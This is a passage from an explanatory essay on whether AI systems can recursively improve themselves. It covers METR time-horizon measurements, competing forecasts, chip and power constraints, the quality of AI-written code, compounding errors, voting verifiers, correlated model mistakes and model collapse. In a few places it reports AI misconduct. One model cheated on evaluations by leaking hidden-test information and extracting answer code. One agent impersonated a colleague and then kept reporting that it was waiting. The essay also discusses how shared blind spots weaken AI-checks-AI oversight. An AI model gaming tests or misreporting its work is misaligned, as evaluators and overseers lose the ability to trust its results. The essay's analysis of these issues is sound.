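The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert calls this kind of loop "lossy self-improvement". Models help build their successors, but friction uses up part of the gain in each round. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, this means the elasticities add up to less than 1. METR notes that Lambert reserves "recursive self-improvement" for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. He can therefore accept most of the evidence that AI speeds up research and still deny that recursive self-improvement has begun.

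METR's finding doesn't exclude this view, and it may not even be about agents. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024. OpenAI introduced reasoning models that year, which learn by trial and error to work through a problem before answering, and coding agents were then too weak to explain the change. Improvement in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount a year later, perhaps because Anthropic was late in getting the same benefit from the same kind of training.

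This would explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models, but not why METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI after seeing the redacted evidence. Still, nostalgebraist also observes that each company's progress was roughly steady both before and after its jump. A loop above the threshold would keep speeding up progress, which a single jump doesn't show.

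### Chips, power, repairs and money

The condition for self-sustaining acceleration assumes a fixed amount of computing, but laboratories have never had to work with a fixed amount. The world's stock of AI computing grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. This growth depends on very few companies. Nvidia designs most of the chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones. TSMC depends on ASML, a Dutch company and the only supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest chip patterns. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the fast memory used with these chips.

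An AI system that designed a better chip would still have to wait for these companies to make it. New factories take years to build. Data centres need land, cooling, electricity, large transformers and the consent of people living nearby. In the first three months of 2026, developers cancelled at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States because of local opposition.

The equipment also breaks. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that software handled nearly all of these, and that only three required significant manual work. This is encouraging for automation, but restarting a run on other chips doesn't repair the faulty one. People eventually have to make, deliver and install a replacement.

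All of this costs more than AI companies earn. Their revenue has roughly tripled each year, but investors still fund much of their spending. Cunningham and colleagues include money as another loop, in which better models bring in more revenue, which buys more chips for producing better models. This loop can strengthen an acceleration, but its speed is limited by construction, and it can stop if investors lose confidence.

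If chip deliveries stopped tomorrow, a laboratory could keep improving its software on the chips it already has, which last for years. A supply chain with few suppliers is therefore strong evidence against an AI system that needs no people at all, and against decades of growth without people, but weak evidence against a year or two of rapid progress in software.

### 2027 or 2040?

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, expects rapid acceleration. Its forecasts had barely changed in August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead), but three months later it revised them a great deal because of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. They define this as roughly the point at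 which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

They calculate from METR's figures that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. They then used several methods to estimate what might follow. If models' skill at choosing experiments keeps improving at its recent rate, without accelerating further, it will reach the required level by the end of 2027. Extrapolating from staff-reported productivity gains gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to cases that match the 1.7-fold speedup, gives February 2027.

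Several methods roughly agree, but most of them extend a recent trend at the same company, so their agreement is less reassuring than it sounds. Lifland and colleagues say they reached no firm conclusion about why their earlier model was so wrong. A surprise of that size is a good reason to expect faster progress, but also to trust the model's new date less.

The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. The 2027 date is for automating AI research, a much smaller task than automating everything, so the two aren't directly comparable. Forecasts of AI that outperforms every human expert allow a closer comparison. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce such AI before 2029, while Lifland and colleagues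 give 35–65% over a period one year shorter. They still disagree, but by less than the 13 years between the two dates suggests.

Whether the acceleration continues depends largely on the strength of the feedback loop between better AI and faster AI research. The 2027 forecast assumes that progress on benchmarks carries over to research judgement, and that no shortage of chips or data slows the process before it gets there. In work that Cunningham and colleagues cite, however, Erdil and two co-authors argued that a lack of good training data could hold models back. According to Whitfill and Wu, an earlier study by Erdil of past progress in software found mixed evidence on whether research yields enough improvement to sustain explosive progress, even with plenty of computing power.

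Others fall between the two. Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz. In August 2025, before most of this evidence existed, METR asked experts how likely it was that the combined growth rate of computing and algorithms would triple by 2029. The experts' median estimate was 20%, and the median among a group of forecasters with strong track records was 8%.

The next year should provide a better test than any of these forecasts. If Anthropic's index keeps rising by about 29 points a year, the doubling was probably a one-time jump, and the case for 2027 weakens. If it rises by 40 or 50 points without a matching increase in computing, the loop is probably above its threshold, at least for now.

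## Where does AI-written code still fall short?

Forecasts of rapid acceleration assume that agents can finish long pieces of work without help. Critics used to doubt this, but much of the evidence for that doubt is out of date. In March 2025, the best models succeeded about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR report (Kinniment, Shetty et al.), put that task length at up to 27 hours for the best public models, on new and harder tasks with answers that a computer can check.

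### How METR times a task

METR calls this length a model's time horizon. To measure it, METR first has skilled people do the tasks and records how long the successful ones take. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, METR counts it as a four-hour task, because it uses the geometric mean (here, the square root of 2 × 8). Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to their successes and failures. In its simple form, the curve gives the chance of completing a task of length *t* as

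1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. A horizon of 27 hours means that a model would fail about half the tasks that take a person that long. The model itself may need much less time.

Kinniment and colleagues found that models' time horizons, the length of tasks they can complete, are doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing about tenfold a year. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat skilled people who tried the same tasks.

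A 50% success rate isn't much use to a system with nobody to catch its failures, though. METR also estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Its first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. In the formula, this gives a β of about 0.53, so doubling a task's length lowers the odds of success by only about 30%. The odds fall slowly because length is a rough guide to difficulty, and models fail some short tasks while completing some very long ones. But this slow decline also means that raising the success rate from 50% to 80% requires tasks about a fourteenth as long.

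The trend is better established than any single time horizon estimate. By March, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the old set of tasks had become too easy to give a precise estimate. Only 19 tasks were longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably.

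Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that most of the human times for METR's newer, harder tasks are estimates. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated how much errors in human times could matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were all wrong by about as much as people differ from one another, the horizons changed by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that large would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

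A tenfold increase in the time a task takes people also doesn't always make it harder for models by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Getting from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than getting from 30-minute tasks to five-hour ones. If anything, this makes the progress since early 2025 more impressive, because it happened in the range where difficulty rises faster with task length.

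Cheating is a newer problem. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the horizon it measured depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model put code in its trial submissions that exposed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. A company can discard such results once it notices them, but a system that had to check its own successors would also need a way to detect them.

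### Work that a computer can't score

Kinniment and colleagues also gave models tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff rated the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

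Models are getting better at designing tests. METR rated the results from a year ago "clearly below the bar" and those of Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Presumably that bar is lower than the one METR would set for using a test in its own research, since its staff found none of the tests useful. This weakness matters more than most for self-improvement, because a test of an AI system is a verifier. An AI system that could write excellent code but couldn't design a good test of its successor would still need people to design one.

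METR's evaluations of individual models show a similar pattern. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. But it occasionally misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. Three months later, METR (2026) found Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. METR has too few tasks that test judgement to estimate how quickly models are improving at it, and Matt Putz, a co-author of the report, expects making that estimate to remain difficult.

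Everyday work inside AI companies is also harder for models than METR's benchmark. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on the jobs its employees assign than on METR's original tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that extrapolations of METR's chart are badly misleading. At 80% reliability, Naam puts the time horizon for real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, while extrapolations for the same models are 33 and 41 times as long.

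Naam's criticism applies more to the extrapolations than to METR's measurements. One extrapolation puts the 80% horizon of the best models at 26.7 hours in September 2026. Two months later, METR measured no more than 27 hours at 50%, and a model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon. Naam also addresses the objection that some of the jobs employees assign may be impossible. Even so, a horizon of minutes is far shorter than one of hours. OpenAI's figure rose between June and October, but much more slowly than the extrapolations predicted.

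### Passing the tests isn't the same as being worth keeping

A test shows that a program gives the right output for certain inputs, but it shows little about how hard the program will be to change later. Suppose a report generator crashes whenever a customer has no orders. One programmer finds the function that returns a faulty list and corrects it. Another adds a line to the report generator that skips customers with no orders. Both fixes pass the test, but the second leaves the faulty function in place, and anyone who later uses it to write an invoice generator will run into the same bug.

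Early in 2026, four active maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three Python projects. The changes had passed the automatic tests in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, and the maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written them. To account for how strict they were, the maintainers also reviewed some of the original human fixes, and they accepted 68% of those. Even after an adjustment for that strictness, they would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes. Some were only untidy, but others broke other code or didn't properly fix the problem.

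The agents had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would usually revise a change after a maintainer objected. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the acceptance rate is probably better now. Its gain over Claude Opus 4 was mostly in code quality, which suggests that the gap was already narrowing. Across all five models, maintainer acceptance rose more slowly than test scores, but the difference is not statistically significant when only the best models of their time are compared.

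Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI has pointed out that the tests in these benchmarks come from real projects and were written to check one particular fix, so they can reject a correct solution that works differently. This was rare in the maintainers' review, which looked at rejected AI-written fixes for 27 problems and found a valid fix for only one of the problems.

### Adding to the same program again and again

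In most benchmarks, an agent makes one change to a program that people wrote. An AI system that codes itself would have to build on its own earlier decisions, and *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents do that. It has 36 programming problems, each with three to eight rounds, for a total of 196 rounds. The agent writes a program from scratch in the first round, then extends its own code to meet a new requirement in each later round. It never sees the tests and doesn't remember its earlier sessions, so it has only the code to work from.

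One of the problems is to build a tool for searching source code. In the first round, the tool only has to handle Python. The second round adds JavaScript and C++, later ones add more complicated kinds of search and automatic corrections, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters details of Python throughout its first version will have to rewrite a lot of code in rounds two and five.

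None of the 15 models completed any problem from beginning to end. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test in 14.8% of the rounds. This is a harsh measure because each round repeats the tests from earlier ones, so one early mistake can make every later round fail. GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of rounds when only the new tests counted, and 66.8% when only the main features counted. So it usually built what the requirement asked for but failed on less obvious cases. Across the models, the share of rounds with working main features fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end, while the cost of a round more than doubled. Bad code may not explain the whole fall, since later requirements may be harder.

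Orlanski and colleagues measured the code's condition separately. They gave each function a weight equal to its complexity (roughly, the number of paths through it) times the square root of its length in lines. "Erosion" is the share of the total weight in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has ten small functions with a weight of 20 each, and one big function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, for a weight of 200. Erosion is 200/400, or 50%. If an agent then adds a feature to the big function, raising its complexity to 30 and its length to 144 lines, its weight becomes 360 and erosion rises to 360/560, or 64%. Even if the new feature works perfectly, the next one will be harder to add.

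Erosion rose in 77% of the runs, and the share of duplicated or needlessly wordy lines rose in 75.5%. Compared with 473 open-source Python projects, the agents' code had twice the erosion and 2.3 times the share of such lines, and both grew several times faster. People had a slight advantage in this comparison, since established projects have reviewers and the agents had none.

Whether the problem is shrinking depends on whose models one looks at:

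| Model | Rounds with every test passed | Erosion | Redundant lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 70% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 75% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 76% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 9.7% | 73% | 50% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 64% | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 51% | 33% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 49% | 32% |

Between the first and last versions in the table, OpenAI's models improved considerably, while Anthropic's got slightly worse on all three measures. Both companies' models got much better at long tasks in general over the same period, so more capable models evidently don't automatically write tidier code. All these models are at least two generations behind the best of December 2026, which may do better.

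*SWE-CI* (2026) counts code as maintainable if later changes to it still work. In its experiments, 20 models from eight providers struggled to maintain the quality of a codebase over a long series of changes. Their main problem was regressions, which are changes that break something that used to work.

### A compiler for $20,000

The largest programs that agents have built are more impressive than one would expect from these scores. Cotra mentions a web browser, a port of a large game and a C compiler, each of which would take a person weeks or months. The compiler, which translates C programs into processor instructions, is a useful case because its failures are documented as well as its successes. Nicholas Carlini, the Anthropic researcher who ran the project, described both in February 2026.

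Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on a compiler in parallel, in nearly 2,000 sessions over about two weeks, at a cost of about $20,000. They produced roughly 100,000 lines of code, and the compiler could build Linux for three families of processor.

Carlini didn't write the compiler's code, but put a lot of work into things around it, such as the tests, the feedback the agents saw and the way they divided up the work. When the agents began to compile Linux, they all hit the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini then had GCC, an established compiler, build most of Linux in each trial and the new compiler build only the remaining files, so that each agent could look for bugs in a different part. This method needed a working C compiler, which people had already spent decades writing.

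The new compiler still needed GCC for one small part of the code that starts Linux on an ordinary PC. The code it produced ran more slowly than GCC's, even with GCC's optimisations switched off. Near the end of the project, new features and bug fixes often broke things that had worked. Carlini added stricter automatic checks. He also tried hard to remove several of the compiler's limitations, but did not fully succeed.

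C is also about as well specified as software gets, and Cotra thinks agents already had horizons of more than 100 hours on tasks of that kind in March. It is harder to say how agents would do on large projects that are less well specified. Cotra suggests that most of these are bundles of shorter tasks. If so, agents that can reliably do two weeks' work might manage a project of any size, with some dividing up the work and others doing the pieces. But Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because people on a project also rely on a shared sense of the whole that they never write down. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs that sense might itself take two months. The compiler's regressions look like what one would expect when no agent understands the whole program.

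### Lehman's laws

Long before there were coding agents, the computer scientist Meir Lehman studied how large programs change over the years, starting with IBM's OS/360 operating system. From 1974 onwards Lehman set out several "laws" of software evolution. They are generalisations from experience, and two of them matter here:

1. A program in use must keep changing, or it becomes steadily less useful.
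2. As a program changes, its complexity grows unless somebody works to reduce it.

Lehman meant his laws for programs that are part of the world they serve, such as a payroll system, which has to change whenever tax law does. He didn't mean them for programs that only have to meet a fixed specification, such as one that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which can stay as it is once it is correct. The C compiler is closer to the fixed kind, but the software that trains and runs AI models has to keep changing because new chips, training methods and attacks keep arriving. An AI system that coded itself would have to do the upkeep described in Lehman's second law indefinitely.

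The agents in SlopCodeBench mostly didn't keep their code tidy when their instructions asked only for a working solution. Orlanski and colleagues then tried instructions that asked for good code, which lowered the initial share of redundant lines by up to about a third but didn't slow the later decline. The study's two measures of code quality still worsened by an average of 1.3 percentage points a round. At that rate, a program that starts out 13 points cleaner because of the instructions will, after ten rounds, be as untidy as a program written without them was at the start. The instructions also raised the cost by 12% and slightly lowered the number of tests passed.

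This result is weaker than it may seem, because nobody gave the agents a round just for tidying up, as a human team might do every few months. Agents can do such work when somebody assigns it, and Claude's 800 fixes at Anthropic in April were largely cleanup. Agents are also cheaper and more patient than people, as Cotra points out, so they could keep far better project records than any human team would. They could even rewrite a tangled program from scratch, which human teams seldom dare to do because it takes years. If a rewrite costs $20,000, Lehman's second law may matter less.

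However, a rewrite has to be checked against what the old program did, and people come to rely on behavior that nobody wrote down or tested. A new version can pass every test and still break that behavior. Someone also has to decide that upkeep is worth doing. A loop like the Darwin Gödel Machine selects agents by their scores on programming tasks, and cleaning up the code doesn't raise the score until much later, if ever. A self-improving system would need a verifier that rewards work whose benefits come many rounds later.

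### Security and the shortage of reviewers

Security flaws tend to get past tests for the same reason that untidy code does. Most tests check that a program does what it should, and a program with a security flaw can do that while also letting an attacker do something else. In late 2025, Songwen Zhao and colleagues gave agents 200 tasks from open-source projects. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4 produced working code for 61% of them, but secure code for only 10.5%. Human programmers had also introduced flaws on these tasks, so the results are weak evidence of how agents compare with people. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025, and models have become much more capable since then.

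Newer models may have the skill to avoid most of these flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol found weaknesses in METR's tests unprompted, and finding a weakness in a test takes much the same skill as finding one in a website. But a model that can find flaws might not look for them while writing a feature, just as a busy programmer might not. A second agent whose only job is to attack the code would probably catch more.

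Human review has been the usual safeguard against bad structure and security flaws, and there isn't enough of it. A team that used to spend an hour a day reading new code would need a full working day if it produced eight times as much, as Anthropic's engineers now do.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents should replace people as code reviewers. Part of its evidence is that SWE-bench scores rose from under 2% to over 70% in about two years. That shows agents can fix bugs, but SWE-bench scores fixes with automatic tests, and maintainers rejected about half of the fixes that passed. The scores therefore can't show that agents notice what a human reviewer would.

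Anthropic believes that Claude's code is now about as good as its engineers' code, but it has better evidence from testing its Claude reviewer on past bugs. The reviewer caught about a third of these bugs, which is a real gain because human reviewers had missed them all. It would still be a weak defence on its own, especially when the same model wrote the code and may overlook the same things when reviewing it as when writing it.

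## Do errors pile up when a system builds on its own work?

The simplest argument that a self-building AI would break down is that small error rates compound. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and a single failure ruins the job, then an *n*-step job succeeds with probability *p*^*n*. At 99% per step, an agent gets through 100 steps without a mistake 37% of the time, and through 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. Building a frontier model takes far more than 1,000 steps.

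By the same formula, a small gain in accuracy per step lets a model complete much longer jobs. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* how many steps a model can take before its chance of a perfect run falls to one half. If *p* is the chance of getting each step right, the answer is ln(0.5)/ln(*p*), or 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. That gain of less than one percentage point would hardly show on a test of single questions, but it makes the longest feasible job ten times longer.

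Both calculations assume that every step is equally likely to fail, whatever came before it, and that nobody repairs mistakes. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk that included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Researchers have since tested both assumptions.

### Does the risk change as an agent works?

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord, of the University of Oxford, applied the first assumption to METR's early data. His model has a constant hazard rate, which means that an agent that hasn't yet failed always has the same chance of failing in the next minute of work, measured by the time a person would need. The agent's 50% time horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive isotope. If it has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

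If the hazard is constant, an agent's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model in the data, METR had measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR had measured 15. Ord's curve fitted the AI results about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter fewer, but it fitted human results less well. People succeeded about half the time at tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, their success rate would fall to about 6% at 12 hours, but it was still more than 20%.

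In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted the data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard change during a task. If *h* is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

0.5^((*t*/*h*)^*k*)

When the shape *k* is 1, the hazard is constant, as in Ord's model. The hazard falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. Hamilton estimated that *k* was below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. In February, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the constant rate was probably wrong.

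The difference matters most far from the 50% horizon:

| Task length, as a multiple of the 50% horizon | Constant hazard (*k* = 1) | Falling hazard (*k* = 0.7) | People's shape (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 97% | 88% |
| 0.1 | 93% | 87% | 74% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 6% | 16% | 31% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 3% | 20% |

A falling hazard makes very long unattended jobs more likely to succeed. With a shape of 0.7, a system that could recognise success would need about four attempts for an even chance of finishing a job four times its horizon, compared with eleven under a constant hazard. But short jobs become less dependable, and a self-building system would have to do many of them. Ten jobs, each a tenth of the horizon, would all succeed 50% of the time under a constant hazard, but only 25% of the time with a shape of 0.7 if the hazard starts afresh with each job.

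High reliability also becomes much harder to reach. A model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% reliability, about the longest METR has reported, would have a 99% horizon of 23 minutes under a constant hazard and less than four minutes under a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.7. Ord notes that METR's type of curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Nobody has enough data to choose between the two curves.

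### The falling hazard may be an illusion

In November, Zhao (2026) argued in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves of this kind can't show a falling hazard, because they compare different tasks. For example, an agent might get through each hour of an easy task 90% of the time and each hour of a hard task 30% of the time. If half the tasks of each length are easy, it succeeds on 60% of one-hour tasks, 45% of two-hour tasks and 38% of three-hour tasks. Read as a single survival curve, these rates would suggest that the risk of failure falls from 40% in the first hour to 25% in the second and 16% in the third. But the risk is constant within each task, and only appears to fall because the long tasks that the agent completes are mostly easy ones. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

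Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the hazard changes within tasks. In the example, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed 45% of the time, the same as the success rate on two-hour tasks. Pairs of runs would do worse than single runs of tasks twice as long if the hazard fell within tasks, and better if it rose. Zhao made this comparison with METR's published runs and found no model with clear signs of a falling hazard. For the five most capable models in the older of two data sets, the runs suggested a rising hazard. In the newer data, the evidence for a rising hazard was weaker, and it disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had timed.

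The test assumes, among other things, that one run's failure doesn't make another's more likely and that longer tasks aren't harder per hour. Even a rising hazard might only mean that difficulty grows faster than human working time. So it remains open whether agents become more or less reliable as they work.

Direct measurements are mixed too. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that success falls faster than the simple formula predicts as tasks get longer. This was true of one model, Qwen3 30B, which succeeded 22.2% of the time on tasks about four times as long, against a predicted 33.0%. But the average over all ten models in the study fell only from 76.3% to 50.5%, while the formula predicts that a model starting at 76.3% would drop to about 34%.

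Sinha and colleagues found that a model's earlier errors can make later ones more likely. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task needs no planning, and nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best in this test made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time. The researchers then put wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. The more they put in, the worse the models did at turn 100, apparently because a model trained to continue a text will also continue a pattern of mistakes. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reason before answering didn't, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The leading models now reason this way, so this particular problem may be largely gone.

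### What checking can do

A verifier changes the chance of success more than any of these curves. Suppose a process makes one error every 100 steps, and the verifier catches 95% of them. If the agent then redoes those steps correctly, one error in 2,000 steps gets through. The chance of completing 1,000 steps rises from almost nothing to about 61%. The chance of completing 10,000 is still under 1%, so a verifier of fixed quality lets a job run about 20 times longer, but not indefinitely.

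Agents often fail to act even when they have evidence of an error. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of older systems in which several agents work together. The decisive errors typically occurred less than a fifth of the way through a run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on that evidence.

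In a case they describe from another set of runs, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

All 95 runs failed, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents notice a mistake and recover. Restoring the agent to an earlier saved state would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

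The general theory of checking is older than any of these systems. Von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, asked whether a machine made of parts that sometimes fail could be more reliable than the parts. The lectures appeared in print in 1956. The basic method is to build three copies of a machine, give them the same input, and accept the answer that at least two of them produce. If each copy errs with probability η and the part that counts the votes errs with probability ε, the result is wrong with probability

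ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

If three copies each err independently 1% of the time and a perfect counter takes the majority vote, the result is wrong about 0.03% of the time. If the counter itself errs once in 1,000 times, the rate rises to 0.13%, mostly because of the counter. Von Neumann therefore spread the voting through the whole machine. He proved that designers can keep its error rate low for calculations of any length if the parts are reliable enough. In one construction, each part had to fail less than about 0.7% of the time.

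A computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes that each failed once in 200 operations would have needed about 14,000-fold duplication to run for eight hours between errors. But 25% more duplication would have made it 1,600 times as reliable.

All of this depends on the copies failing largely independently. If they all fail on the same inputs, voting leaves the error rate at 1%, whether there are three copies or 14,000. Von Neumann warned that this is a particular danger in machines that take their own output back as input, because they can store a mistake and keep repeating it.

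### A million steps without an error

Voting has worked for language models on at least one very long task. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues tested it on the Towers of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. Models working alone had failed after a few hundred moves at most.

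The system used a small, cheap model, GPT-4.1 mini, and asked it for only one move at a time. It sampled answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. If a model is right with probability *p*, and its wrong answers all agree (the worst case), a lead of *k* votes picks the right move with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*). For a model that errs once in 1,000 moves, a lead of three cuts the error rate to about one in a billion. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer jobs don't need much more voting per step.

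Errors weren't fully independent even here. One move took 18 rounds of voting. The system threw away answers that were very long or in the wrong format, since both tended to mean the model's reasoning had gone wrong. When Meyerson and colleagues tried repairing badly formatted answers instead, the first two votes were both wrong on far more moves than chance would explain.

This is good evidence that the *p*^*n* argument doesn't rule out long jobs, but the puzzle was ideal for voting. Every prompt contained the correct strategy, every move had exactly one right answer, and the program could compare answers character by character. Agents that design an experiment, by contrast, will rarely produce identical designs, and a majority of them may prefer a bad one.

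### Do AI systems share blind spots?

A second verifier that also catches 95% of errors, independently of the first, would raise the chance of completing those 1,000 steps from 61% to about 98%. But if it misses exactly the same errors as the first, the chance stays at 61%. So when models check other models, how similar their mistakes are matters as much as how many they make.

The evidence so far suggests that a model checking another model's work may miss errors because the two can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Models from the same developer or with the same basic design agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more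 capable, even after accounting for their agreement on right answers. Mistakes would probably overlap most when a model checks its own successor, because the two would share a developer and much of their training.

Using models from several companies may not reduce errors much. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 questions, and the correlation between their errors averaged 0.77. Among human forecasters it is usually between 0.1 and 0.3, though the comparison is rough because the human figures come from earlier research. If three forecasters are equally good, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error by two-thirds when their errors are independent, by about half at a correlation of 0.2, and by only 15% at 0.77. Some correlation can also come from surprising events, which make nearly every forecaster wrong in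 the same direction, whether or not they think alike.

Different kinds of AI system can also share blind spots. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper and faster type of AI grader. The language models made nearly all of the confident errors that one such grader made, even when they put a lot of effort into each judgement. Some of these may not have been real errors, since the human graders might have followed unwritten conventions.

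Checks such as compiling or running the code are more likely to be independent than a model's opinion of it. A compiler rejects invalid code however convincing it looks, and a training run can crash even if a reviewing model found no fault in the code. A system that uses these checks therefore doesn't rely entirely on two models making different mistakes. But the checks can be too narrow, and a model usually writes the tests and interprets the results.

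### Training on the output of earlier models

A successor could inherit gaps in knowledge as well as faulty aims from the model that trains it. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes model collapse, in which each generation learns from text that the last one produced. Rare things disappear first. If something appears on average once in every 1,000 examples, a sample of 1,000 will miss it 37% of the time, and a model trained only on that sample has no way to recover it. Over many generations, the output becomes more and more uniform. Limits in what a model can represent and in how well training works add further errors.

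In one experiment, researchers trained successive generations of a small language model, OPT-125m, each on text generated by the one before. Given a passage on medieval church towers, the original model continued with more about churches. By the fifth generation, the continuation was about something that "had been translated into more than 100" languages. But when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

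Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) asked in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* what happens if nobody throws the old data away. They trained series of small language models on children's stories. When each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, the models got steadily worse. When the new stories joined the old ones, the models stayed as good or improved slightly. (The "original" stories were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.)

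They also proved this for a simple statistical model. With replacement, every generation adds the same amount of error, so 100 generations add 100 times as much as one. With accumulation, generation *i* adds only 1/*i*² as much as the first, so the total (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) never exceeds 1.65 times the first generation's error. But in their image models, error rose slowly even with accumulation, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

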